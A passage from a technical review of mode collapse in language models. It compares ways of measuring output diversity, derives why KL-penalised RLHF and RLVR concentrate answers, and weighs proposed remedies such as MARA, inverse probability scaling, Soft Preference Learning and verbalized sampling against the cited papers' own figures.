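One way to measure variety is to group the answers that mean the same thing and count the groups. People or another language model can do the grouping, or a program can put two answers together whenever their similarity exceeds a threshold. Because similarity comes in degrees, the count depends on the threshold and on the rule for forming groups. Suppose stories A and B have a similarity of 0.85, as do B and C, but A and C have a similarity of only 0.6. A threshold of 0.9 gives three groups. A threshold of 0.8 gives one group if a chain of similar stories is enough, and two if every pair in a group has to pass. Friedman and Dieng raise the same objection to measures that need a threshold or a grid size.

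A plain count of clusters is also three whether a model puts 98% of its answers in one cluster and 1% in each of two others, or divides them equally among the three. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the kinds are from one another). They tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 simulated vectors or Wikipedia texts, changing one property at a time. Several measures performed better than mean pairwise distance on all three properties. Graph Entropy, which links the embeddings into a network and measures the network's structure, performed best overall. Changes in disparity were the hardest to detect.

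These results are a good reason not to rely on mean pairwise distance alone. They don't show which measure to use for mode collapse, where a researcher might have sixteen answers to one prompt instead of 10,000 texts on up to fifty topics.

### When wording and meaning move apart

The invented stories below show why surface diversity can't stand in for semantic diversity.

| Different plots, shared wording | Shared plot, different wording |
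|---|---|
| The girl opened the door and found a dragon. | A baker finds her late father's recipe and reopens the shop. |
| The girl opened the door and found a corpse. | After discovering dad's handwritten instructions, one pastry cook restarts his business. |
| The girl opened the door and found a letter. | Old notes turn up, so the daughter fires those ovens again. |

The stories about the girl contain 27 words, of which 10 are different, a ratio of 0.37. The bakery stories contain 33 words, of which 32 are different, a ratio of 0.97. But a reader would probably say that the girl is at the start of three different stories, and that the bakery stories are all the same one. Suppose an ideal embedding model gave each pair of girl stories a similarity of 0.3 and each pair of bakery stories 0.9. The Vendi Score would then be 2.8 for the girl and 1.3 for the bakery. If training moved a model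 from the first kind of output to the second, surface diversity would more than double and semantic diversity would fall by half. (A real embedding model might well rate the girl stories as more alike than a reader would, because they share so many words.)

Karouzos and colleagues found that in stories written by Olmo 3, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the base model and the final reasoning version, while mean pairwise embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They conclude that the trained model expresses much the same content in more varied words. Some of the rise in EAD could instead come from training that stops the repetition loops base models are prone to, which raises EAD even if the answers become no more different from one another. Stopping the loops would not explain the fall in embedding distance.

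### Setting wrong answers aside

None of these measures reflects how good an answer is, so Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi Score alongside a measure of quality.

Where a program can check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues go further and compute mean pairwise distance twice, once over all outputs ($D_a$) and once over the correct ones ($D_c$). The gap $D_a - D_c$ indicates how much of the variety came from errors. Applied to the invented math models of the previous section, with a distance of 1 between different kinds of answer and 0 within a kind, the two figures are:

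| Model | $D_a$, all outputs | $D_c$, correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Mistakes removed | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Mistakes and most methods removed | 0.08 | 0.08 |

When training removes only the mistakes, $D_a$ falls by a third and $D_c$ doesn't change. When training also removes most of the valid methods, $D_a$ falls by 0.85 and $D_c$ by 0.54, so about 64% of the fall in $D_a$ comes from reduced variety among correct answers.

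On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the Olmo 3 base model had a $D_a$ of 0.411 and a $D_c$ of 0.123, so by this measure about 70% of its apparent variety came from programs that didn't work. That figure is approximate because the two averages cover different problems. $D_c$ includes only problems with at least two correct outputs, which tend to be the easier ones. The paper's accuracy figures also conflict. In its quality results, the base model solved 14% of the problems at least once in sixteen attempts, but in its diversity results, 18% of all outputs were correct. Both can't be true of the same outputs, since the share of correct outputs can't exceed the share of problems with at least one correct output.

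The filter is also limited by its check, which counts a four-line program and a four-hundred-line program as equally correct if both pass the tests. The filter can't be used on stories or moral advice, which have no such check.

Another common measure in mathematics and programming is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a problem are correct, the standard estimate is

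$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 correct answers out of 16, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 73%.

Pass@$k$ is useful here because two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly at higher $k$. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With sixteen attempts per problem, the first model solves nearly every problem, while the second still solves only half.

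Pass@k measures the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, not the number of ways it can solve them. A model that repeats one correct proof for each problem gets a perfect score. Random guessing on questions with four options gives a pass@16 of 99%. A high value can therefore reflect useful variety, reliability or luck, and the only way to tell which is to look at the answers.

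Pass@k can also disagree with embedding distance. On HumanEval, the final reasoning version of Olmo 3 had a higher pass@1 than the version that answers directly (87.7% against 81.2%), but the direct version had a higher pass@16 (98.2% against 95.7%). Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning version's extra samples being near-copies. However, the reasoning version was slightly more varied by mean pairwise embedding distance (0.117 against 0.093). Two measures designed for code fit their explanation better. The direct version's correct programs were somewhat more varied according to both an embedding model trained on programs and a comparison of the programs' syntax trees.

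### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A difference in variety between two models is evidence about their training only if other causes of variety, such as temperature, are the same. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6 with a top-p threshold of 0.95, although the base model's recommended settings are 1.0 and 0.7. They also ran the base model at its recommended settings, and found that switching to the matched settings lowered embedding distance by 11% on average, EAD by 18% and the NLI score by 3%. The effect of temperature alone could be larger, because the lower top-p threshold in the recommended settings reduces variety and partly offsets the higher temperature.

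Length affects n-gram measures most directly. It can also affect embeddings, because some embedding models discard everything after the first few hundred tokens. Long stories that all end at a wedding could then look varied if their openings differ. Karouzos and colleagues found that length didn't predict diversity across tasks. Answers to school math problems and to trivia-style questions both averaged about 140 words, but the trivia answers were twice as far apart. This suggests that length doesn't seriously distort comparisons between tasks, but it is weaker evidence about comparisons between two models that write answers of different lengths to the same prompt.

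The prompts have to match as well, and the measure should be calculated separately for each prompt's answers and then averaged, or the result will also reflect differences between the prompts. Researchers also have to decide which text to measure. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning that some models write before they answer, so their figures describe only the final answers.

The number of answers sampled affects some measures more than others. If every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.9, the mean pairwise distance is 0.1 for any number of answers, but the Vendi Score rises from 1.2 for two answers to 1.8 for sixteen. Cluster counts also grow with the number of answers, because rare kinds of answer are more likely to appear. A kind of answer with a probability of 1% has a 15% chance of appearing at least once in sixteen answers and a 63% chance in a hundred.

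Two papers may use the same name for different measures. Su and colleagues found "Remote-Clique" used for the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and for their mean in another. The sum grows roughly with the square of the number of answers.

### Whether the measures agree with people

The most direct test of a diversity measure is to show people two sets of outputs and ask which is more diverse. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using research proposals written by groups of AI agents. Five doctoral students in AI each judged 100 pairs of sets without knowing which system had produced them. The Vendi Score matched the majority judgment in 87% of comparisons and mean pairwise distance in 81%. A third measure, based on each proposal's distance from the average embedding, matched it in 82%.

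This is decent evidence that embeddings capture much of what experts mean by diverse proposals, but weaker evidence that the Vendi Score is the best of the three measures. If all five students judged the same 100 pairs, chance could easily shift each figure by six or seven points. The measures also aren't independent. For vectors of equal length, the average similarity between proposals is almost exactly the square of their average similarity to the mean, so the figures of 81% and 82% are effectively one result. The account of the test omits how often the students agreed with each other, so it's hard to know how close 87% is to the best any measure could do.

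The scores also depend on the embedding model. When Chen and colleagues rescored the same proposals with a second model, the highest Vendi Score among five ways of organising the agents fell from 8.08 to 5.85. The most and least diverse arrangements stayed the same, but two in the middle that had been half a point apart swapped ranks and ended a hundredth of a point apart. Ranking sets by diversity is therefore safer than claiming that one contains eight effective ideas, though a small difference between sets may not hold under another embedding model.

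Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. Su and colleagues note that it is expensive, practical only for small sets of texts, and influenced by how good the texts are. Chen and colleagues had their judges confirm that every set was coherent, on topic and plausible, which helps limit the influence of quality. Their proposals also followed a fixed format of title, motivation, hypothesis and method, partly to keep differences of style out of the embeddings. Poems and stories have no such format and often differ partly in style, so the 87% may not apply to them.

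## Why optimising a reward concentrates output

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, which can conceal mode collapse just as a judge's average score does in an evaluation. Suppose three stories would earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. A model that tells the two better ones equally often averages 0.95, while a model that always tells the first averages 1.0. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so a model trained perfectly on reward alone gives only top-scoring answers. The second story disappears, even though it is almost as good. If two stories tie for the highest reward, reward alone doesn't prevent one of them from disappearing.

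### The optimum under a KL penalty

RLHF normally subtracts a KL penalty from this average. If the model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, the reference model gives it with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and the answer earns a reward of $R(y)$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the best $\pi$, we can define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

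$$G(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $R(y) = \beta \ln G(y) - \beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \beta \ln Z$. If we put this into the objective, the reference terms cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{G(y)}$$

$\beta \ln Z$ doesn't depend on the model. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between the model and $G$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. So $G$ is the optimum, and training with the penalty moves the model towards it.

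Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real language model, because it sums over every possible answer, but it cancels when we compare two answers:

$$\frac{G(a)}{G(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \times e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}$$

The odds of $a$ against $b$ are their odds in the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward gap. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to show how much a small gap can change the odds. With a gap of 0.1, the factor is 1.1 at β = 1, 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, it is about 10⁴³. The factor depends only on the ratio of the reward gap to β, so a value of β means little unless we also know the scale of the rewards.

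A smaller β can also change which answer is most likely. In one of their simulations, an answer with a reward of 0.75 is about 6.7 times as common in the reference model as an answer with a reward of 1.0. At the optimum, the two are equally likely when β is about 0.132, and the higher-reward answer becomes more likely only when β is smaller than that.

### From a modest preference to nearly identical answers

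Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, apply the formula to preference tuning. RLHF and DPO usually assume that the share of people who prefer A to B depends on the reward gap:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

If 60% of people prefer A to B, the reward gap that fits is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often. At the optimum, the odds of A are then $e^{(\ln 1.5)/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$. With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the model gives A 60% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer it. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A about 98% of the time.

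| β | 51% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 80% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98% | all but 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷ | all but 1 in 10⁶⁰ |

Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. They argue that the optimal model would choose one synonym nearly every time, even though people hardly care which one they read. That depends on how close the preference is to even. An exact 50–50 split doesn't change the reference model's odds at any β, and a 51–49 split changes them greatly only when β is near the bottom of the range.

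They also describe a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic geometry and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. If the model chose coordinates 40% of the time, sixteen attempts would almost certainly include the right approach. At β = 0.1 it chooses coordinates 1.7% of the time, so sixteen attempts have about a 24% chance of including it.

Whether the narrowing is mode collapse depends on why the minority disagreed. If people simply have different tastes, B is the better answer for 40% of them. If the 40% were mistaken, favouring A removes errors, as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that raters disagreed 37% of the time in one of their training datasets, and that other researchers attribute much of this disagreement to noise.

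### When correct answers earn the same reward

In RLVR every correct solution typically gets a reward of 1, so the difference in reward between two correct solutions is zero and the exponential factor is 1. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the optimum therefore keeps the reference model's odds between them. If the reference model uses one valid method fifteen times as often as another, so does the optimum, whatever the value of β. The rarer method can still become more common overall, because wrong answers lose probability, but the ratio between the two methods stays the same.

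The invented math model from earlier had three valid methods and was wrong 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the probability of each wrong answer falls by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the correct ones. The correct methods end up with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, as in the version where training removed only the mistakes.

GX-Chen and colleagues would still call such an optimum collapsed if one method were much less probable than the others, because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. This is a reasonable standard when the baseline is the set of acceptable answers. But compared with the reference model, the optimum has lost no variety among correct answers. The equal-reward result therefore explains why RLVR doesn't repair a narrow reference model, but not why RLVR would make one narrower.

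Some researchers have tried to preserve variety by reversing the KL penalty. The usual version, known as reverse KL, averages the log-ratio over the trained model's answers, while forward KL averages it over the reference model's answers. The conventional view is that reverse KL settles on one peak of a distribution and forward KL covers all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this holds for a model too simple to fit its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can fit both peaks with either version. With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is

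$$G_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference odds. If two equally common answers earn 1.0 and 0.9 and β is 0.001, the better one receives about 99.5% of the probability. That is far less extreme than the reverse version's 10⁴³ to 1, but a user would rarely notice the difference.

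### How training favours answers that are already common

These formulas describe where perfect training would end. If developers drop the KL penalty, as Olmo 3's developers did, the formulas can't predict how probability will be divided among correct answers. Every division among equally rewarded answers is then optimal, so the result depends on the path training takes.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study that path in a simplified model with one adjustable score for each possible outcome. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. Each outcome has an advantage $a_i$, its reward minus the current average reward. When training follows the slope of the expected reward, the score of outcome $i$ rises at a rate of $p_i a_i$, so the odds between two outcomes change according to

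$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The probability appears in the rate because the model learns from an outcome only when it produces it. Suppose correct solution A has a probability of 30%, correct solution B has 10%, and wrong answers have 60%. The average reward is 0.4, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.6. But A's score rises at 0.18 and B's at only 0.06. Solving the equations for this example gives the following path:

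| Wrong answers | Solution A | Solution B | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 3 to 1 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 |
| 1% | 95% | 4% | 24 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 74 to 1 |

By the time the model is 99% accurate, B has lost more than half its original probability, even though B was correct every time. This is mode collapse relative to the starting model, and it happened without any reward gap between A and B.

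Sinha and colleagues call collapse under expected reward inevitable, but their equation doesn't support a claim that strong. If all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the odds don't change. In the example, the drift also slows as wrong answers become rarer, and reducing them from 1% to 0.1% takes several times as long as reducing them to 1%. A real language model also has no separate score for each outcome, and an update that strengthens one solution changes the probabilities of others.

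Still, small experiments show the same pattern. Sinha and colleagues trained an agent on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They used GRPO, the common RLVR algorithm that compares each attempt with its group's average, and added a bonus for entropy. The agent ended up going to the destination with 35 paths almost every time. It had found both destinations early in training, so poor exploration wasn't the cause. If language models behave similarly, an idea that can be worded in many ways would have an advantage over an equally good idea with few possible wordings.

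GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. With an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up producing only one number in all but one of the runs, usually 1, which the base model had favoured. Their formula implies that a perfectly trained model would have kept the base model's odds, so these runs seem to have gone past the optimum. The feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe would explain this, since a weak penalty may do little to reverse it within a normal training run.

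### Whether full support rules out collapse

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to insert errors into mathematical solutions and another to detect them. They derive the same KL-penalised optimum but reach the opposite conclusion, that the error-generating model cannot collapse. They base this on a proof that the optimum has full support, meaning it gives every action some probability, if the reference model does, because the exponential factor is always positive.

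The proof is correct, but it rules out only probabilities of exactly zero. If 80% of people prefer A and β is 0.1, the optimum gives B a probability of about one in a million. A user who asked a hundred times would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing B at all. Softmax gives every token a positive probability anyway, so every output was also possible for text-davinci-002 while it kept writing almost the same paragraph about whether bugs are real. Juneja and colleagues also observe that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward actions as β approaches zero. A large enough β does preserve variety, but the proof gives no reason to think that the usual values are large enough.

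### What pass@k comparisons found

The largest body of evidence on RLVR comes from pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They sampled both versions with the same prompts, temperature and top-p threshold. Most of the mathematics comparisons used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

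RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RLVR version when each had 128 attempts per problem. There were more problems that the RLVR version solved on nearly every attempt, but also more that it never solved. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the base model could solve almost every problem that the RLVR model could.

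Lucky guesses could have produced some of the base models' late gains. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. The programming results followed the same pattern, and guessing is very unlikely to pass a full set of programming tests.

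When Yue and colleagues raised the RLVR model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy can explain only part of the difference. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse, even though the penalty might be expected to preserve variety. Six RLVR algorithms, all run without a KL penalty, had similar results, which suggests that the details of any one algorithm matter less than what the algorithms share, including the objective.

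The fall in pass@k must come from imperfect training, such as updates that miss rare correct answers, or habits that help on most problems but hurt on a few. At a KL-penalised optimum, correct answers become more likely relative to wrong ones on every training problem, so pass@k should stay the same or rise at every $k$. Pass@k is also only indirect evidence about variety, because it doesn't count how many different methods the model uses.

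### Replies to the pass@k result

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) criticises pass@k because, at a large $k$, it treats a problem solved once in hundreds of attempts like one solved every time. The paper proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems for which at least a fraction τ of a model's answers are correct. Cover@τ ranks RLVR algorithms differently from pass@k. The criticism matters to someone who needs dependable answers, but it matters less for studying variety, where the aim is to detect rare correct answers.

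Researchers also disagree about the effect of longer training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training exploits what the model already does well, which may narrow the range of problems it can solve, and that prolonged training then encourages exploration and widens that range. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the narrowing to too much training. It tracked individual problems and found that some initially unsolvable ones became solvable within 256 attempts. As training continued, more problems went from solvable to unsolvable, so the overall figure hid the gains.

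An experiment also supports the overtraining account. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, while training on problems with higher success rates lowered it. So RLVR can enable a model to solve new problems, and the choice of training problems affects whether it gains more solvable problems than it loses.

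*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on three mathematics benchmarks and found a much smaller loss. Ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of only 0.5 percentage points. The paper focuses on the problems that a model never solves. Learning to solve them would extend the model's range, but it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

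To get around this, they added worked solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that the model solved only after dozens of attempts and ten that it failed to solve in 256, then fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions before continuing with RLVR. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models. Yue and colleagues had similarly found that training on a stronger model's reasoning extended the range of problems a model could solve. Neither result shows that reward alone would have produced the new solutions, though Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on multi-step agent tasks might supply some of the missing experience.

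*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests why a single entropy setting won't work for all problems. Sharper probabilities often help on problems a model already solves, but they may remove the rare correct attempts on problems it barely solves. Overall, the evidence supports a weaker claim than the original: RLVR often concentrates answers enough to lose some solvable problems, but the size of the loss varies widely and training can reverse it.

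### Separating entropy from the KL penalty

If the objective causes the narrowing, changing the objective should reduce it. Slocum and colleagues start from the fact that the KL penalty combines two things. It equals the cross-entropy between the trained and reference models, which is high when the model gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely, minus the trained model's own entropy. A single β sets the weight of both. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy $H(\pi)$ its own weight α:

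$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The optimum is now proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{R(y)/\alpha}$. In the 60–40 example, keeping β at 0.1 and raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces A's share from 98% to 88%. Raising α also weakens the reference model's preferences, so two answers with equal rewards and reference odds of 15 to 1 end up at about 4 to 1.

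The effect is similar to raising the temperature over whole answers instead of single tokens. Whole answers keep their ranking by probability, so an incoherent story remains less likely than a coherent one.

Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on human preferences and compared their method with DPO at different temperatures. They plotted three measures of quality against three measures of diversity, and their method gave the better trade-off in all nine combinations. When they added more refined sampling methods to the comparison, it did best in six. On the hardest GSM8K problems, with 128 attempts, it scored 10% higher than ordinary DPO and 4% higher than DPO at a raised temperature. Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems, where concentrating on the most likely answer helps.

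### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks the good answer $z$ that is most common under the reference model, where "good" means a reward above some threshold. Every good answer $y$ then receives the reward

$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

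When we put this into the formula for the optimum, the reference probability of $y$ cancels, so all good answers are equally likely. The adjustment can be tiny. If $z$ is fifteen times as common as $y$ and β is 0.001, the extra reward for $y$ is only about 0.003.

When the task was to produce 1 or 2, many MARA runs gave both numbers about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a chat model with 1.7 billion parameters on real user requests, then tested it on creative prompts with a separate reward model. The table compares MARA with GRPO and RLOO, another standard algorithm.

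| Model | Reward on test prompts | EAD (wording) | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA increased the variety of wording, but semantic diversity was no better than with the standard algorithms and remained below its starting level. The forward version produced more distinct kinds of answer, though standard errors of about 0.25 make that difference uncertain. MARA's target may explain the pattern. It makes individual texts equally likely, so a plot the model can word in a thousand ways still gets far more probability than one it can word in ten. This imbalance doesn't arise when the answers are the numbers 1 and 2, because each has only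 one wording.

### Dividing the reward by an outcome's frequency

Sinha and colleagues try to remove the advantage of common outcomes with inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the share of attempts in the group that reached the same outcome. Suppose correct attempts earn a reward of 1, and five of eight attempts reach correct outcome A, one reaches correct outcome B and two are wrong. Each A attempt then receives 1 ÷ 0.625 = 1.6, and the B attempt receives 1 ÷ 0.125 = 8, so A and B each receive 8 in total. In their simplified model, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so correct outcomes with the same reward become equally common.

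They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have a complete list of valid answers, such as all the causal diagrams that fit some data. On the causal problems, the model found 44% of the valid answers with inverse probability scaling and 16% with GRPO. The figures were 90% and 32% for three-dimensional structures, and 61% and 10% for logical rules about genes. These are large gains in variety among correct answers, the kind of variety that matters for mode collapse.

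The method was sensitive to its settings, and its share on the causal problems varied from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and on a limit that keeps rare outcomes from receiving enormous rewards. The method also needs outcomes that repeat. If a model writes eight differently worded stories, each has a frequency of one in eight, so the scaling treats them all alike, even if they share a plot, unless someone first sorts them into kinds.

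Both papers also report experiments in designing drug-like molecules, with REINVENT, an established algorithm, as the baseline. MARA found somewhat more high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, without clearly increasing their structural variety. Sinha and colleagues reported a far larger improvement on a task called ALL-AMIDE, where their method found 1,478 high-scoring molecules and REINVENT found 1. But on a task of the same name, GX-Chen and colleagues needed only about 1,400 scoring calls to find 100 high-scoring molecules with REINVENT, whereas Sinha and colleagues' REINVENT runs had not found 100 after 5,000 calls. The larger improvement may therefore be due in large part to a poorly performing baseline.

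### What the fixes reveal about the cause

The HypoSpace result is the best evidence that the objective itself causes narrowing. Inverse probability scaling and GRPO used the same reward definitions and sampling budgets, and the main change was to remove the specific feedback that, according to the theory, causes the narrowing. Soft Preference Learning provides less specific evidence, because extra entropy would spread out a model's answers whatever had concentrated them. The same applies to MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which gives good answers an additional reward for differing from one another. When researchers asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the MoDA model named 40 different shades and the original model about 18. This shows that training can restore variety, but it doesn't show what had reduced it.

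MARA's results on creative prompts suggest that the reward formula only partly explains why output concentrates in stories and other open-ended text. Its adjustment followed the theory, but semantic diversity stayed below that of the model before training. The formula also takes the reward gaps and the reference odds as given. If raters prefer familiar wording to equally good but less familiar wording (typicality bias), the reward gap will include that preference and a small β will amplify it.

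## How preference judgements and training examples narrow output

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that typicality bias, the preference of raters for familiar text, is a fundamental cause of mode collapse. They connect this bias with psychological findings that people tend to like things they have met before and that text that is easy to read seems truer and better to them. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because the bias is in the judgements themselves. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) involves no reward, but it can also narrow output if its examples are too alike.

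### How typicality bias sharpens the optimum

Zhang and colleagues write the reward as the true quality of an answer, $U(y)$, plus a bonus for being probable under the reference model:

$$R(y) = U(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The number α sets the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the KL-penalised optimum from the previous section gives

$$G(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{U(y)/\beta}$$

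Two equally good answers would keep their reference odds without the bias, but with it, training raises those odds to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the power is 6, so odds of 2 to 1 become 64 to 1. In the earlier colour example, blue would go from 60% to 98.5% and green from 30% to 1.5%, even if nobody thought blue was a better answer. This is equivalent to sampling whole answers at a temperature of one sixth.

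Zhang and colleagues estimated α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Raising an answer's probability score by one standard deviation increased its odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%.

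The bias therefore seems real, but these estimates don't support the 64-to-1 example. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the power in the formula applies to the probability of the whole answer. For two 100-token answers, the total log-probabilities differ by 100 times as much as the averages, so an α of 0.57 becomes 0.0057. At β = 0.1, the power is then only 1.06, and odds of 2 to 1 become 2.1 to 1. At β = 0.01, they become about 3 to 1. For five-token answers, such as names, odds of 2 to 1 become 4.4 to 1 at β = 0.1. By this calculation, the measured bias could noticeably narrow short answers, but it is too weak to make long stories nearly identical unless β is very small.

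Two equally correct answers can also differ in quality, and a base model may assign low probability to one that is clumsy or badly organised. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that improbable text is often defective, so a test of someone's taste for novelty must hold quality constant. Some of the estimated bias may therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five base models on four other preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. These pairs weren't matched for correctness, and GPT-4 made the judgements in one dataset, so the result doesn't reflect only human preferences.

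Using AI judges could create a loop in which post-training narrows a model's writing and the model then rewards narrow writing by other models. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely changed their preferences as judges. This is evidence against a strong version of the loop, though a judge could still have preferred predictable text before post-training.

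### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. They call this verbalized sampling. (*Verbalized Sampling* later appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.)

To explain why it should work, they consider an extreme case, a model that always gives its single most likely response. If a user asks for one joke, the model gives the same joke every time. If the user asks for five, the list is the same every time, but it contains five jokes. If the list comes with probabilities, a program can draw from it in those proportions, which may approximate the base model's distribution. In one test, they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for US states with probabilities and averaged the results of ten trials. The averages were close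 to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text (KL divergence 0.12). Direct requests kept producing a few states, such as California and Texas.

Verbalized sampling produced poems, stories and jokes with 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of those from direct requests. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The table includes a prompt that asks for several answers without probabilities.

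| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list produced most of the improvement, probably because the model had its earlier jokes in context. For stories, the plain list hardly helped, so nearly all of the improvement came from asking for probabilities.

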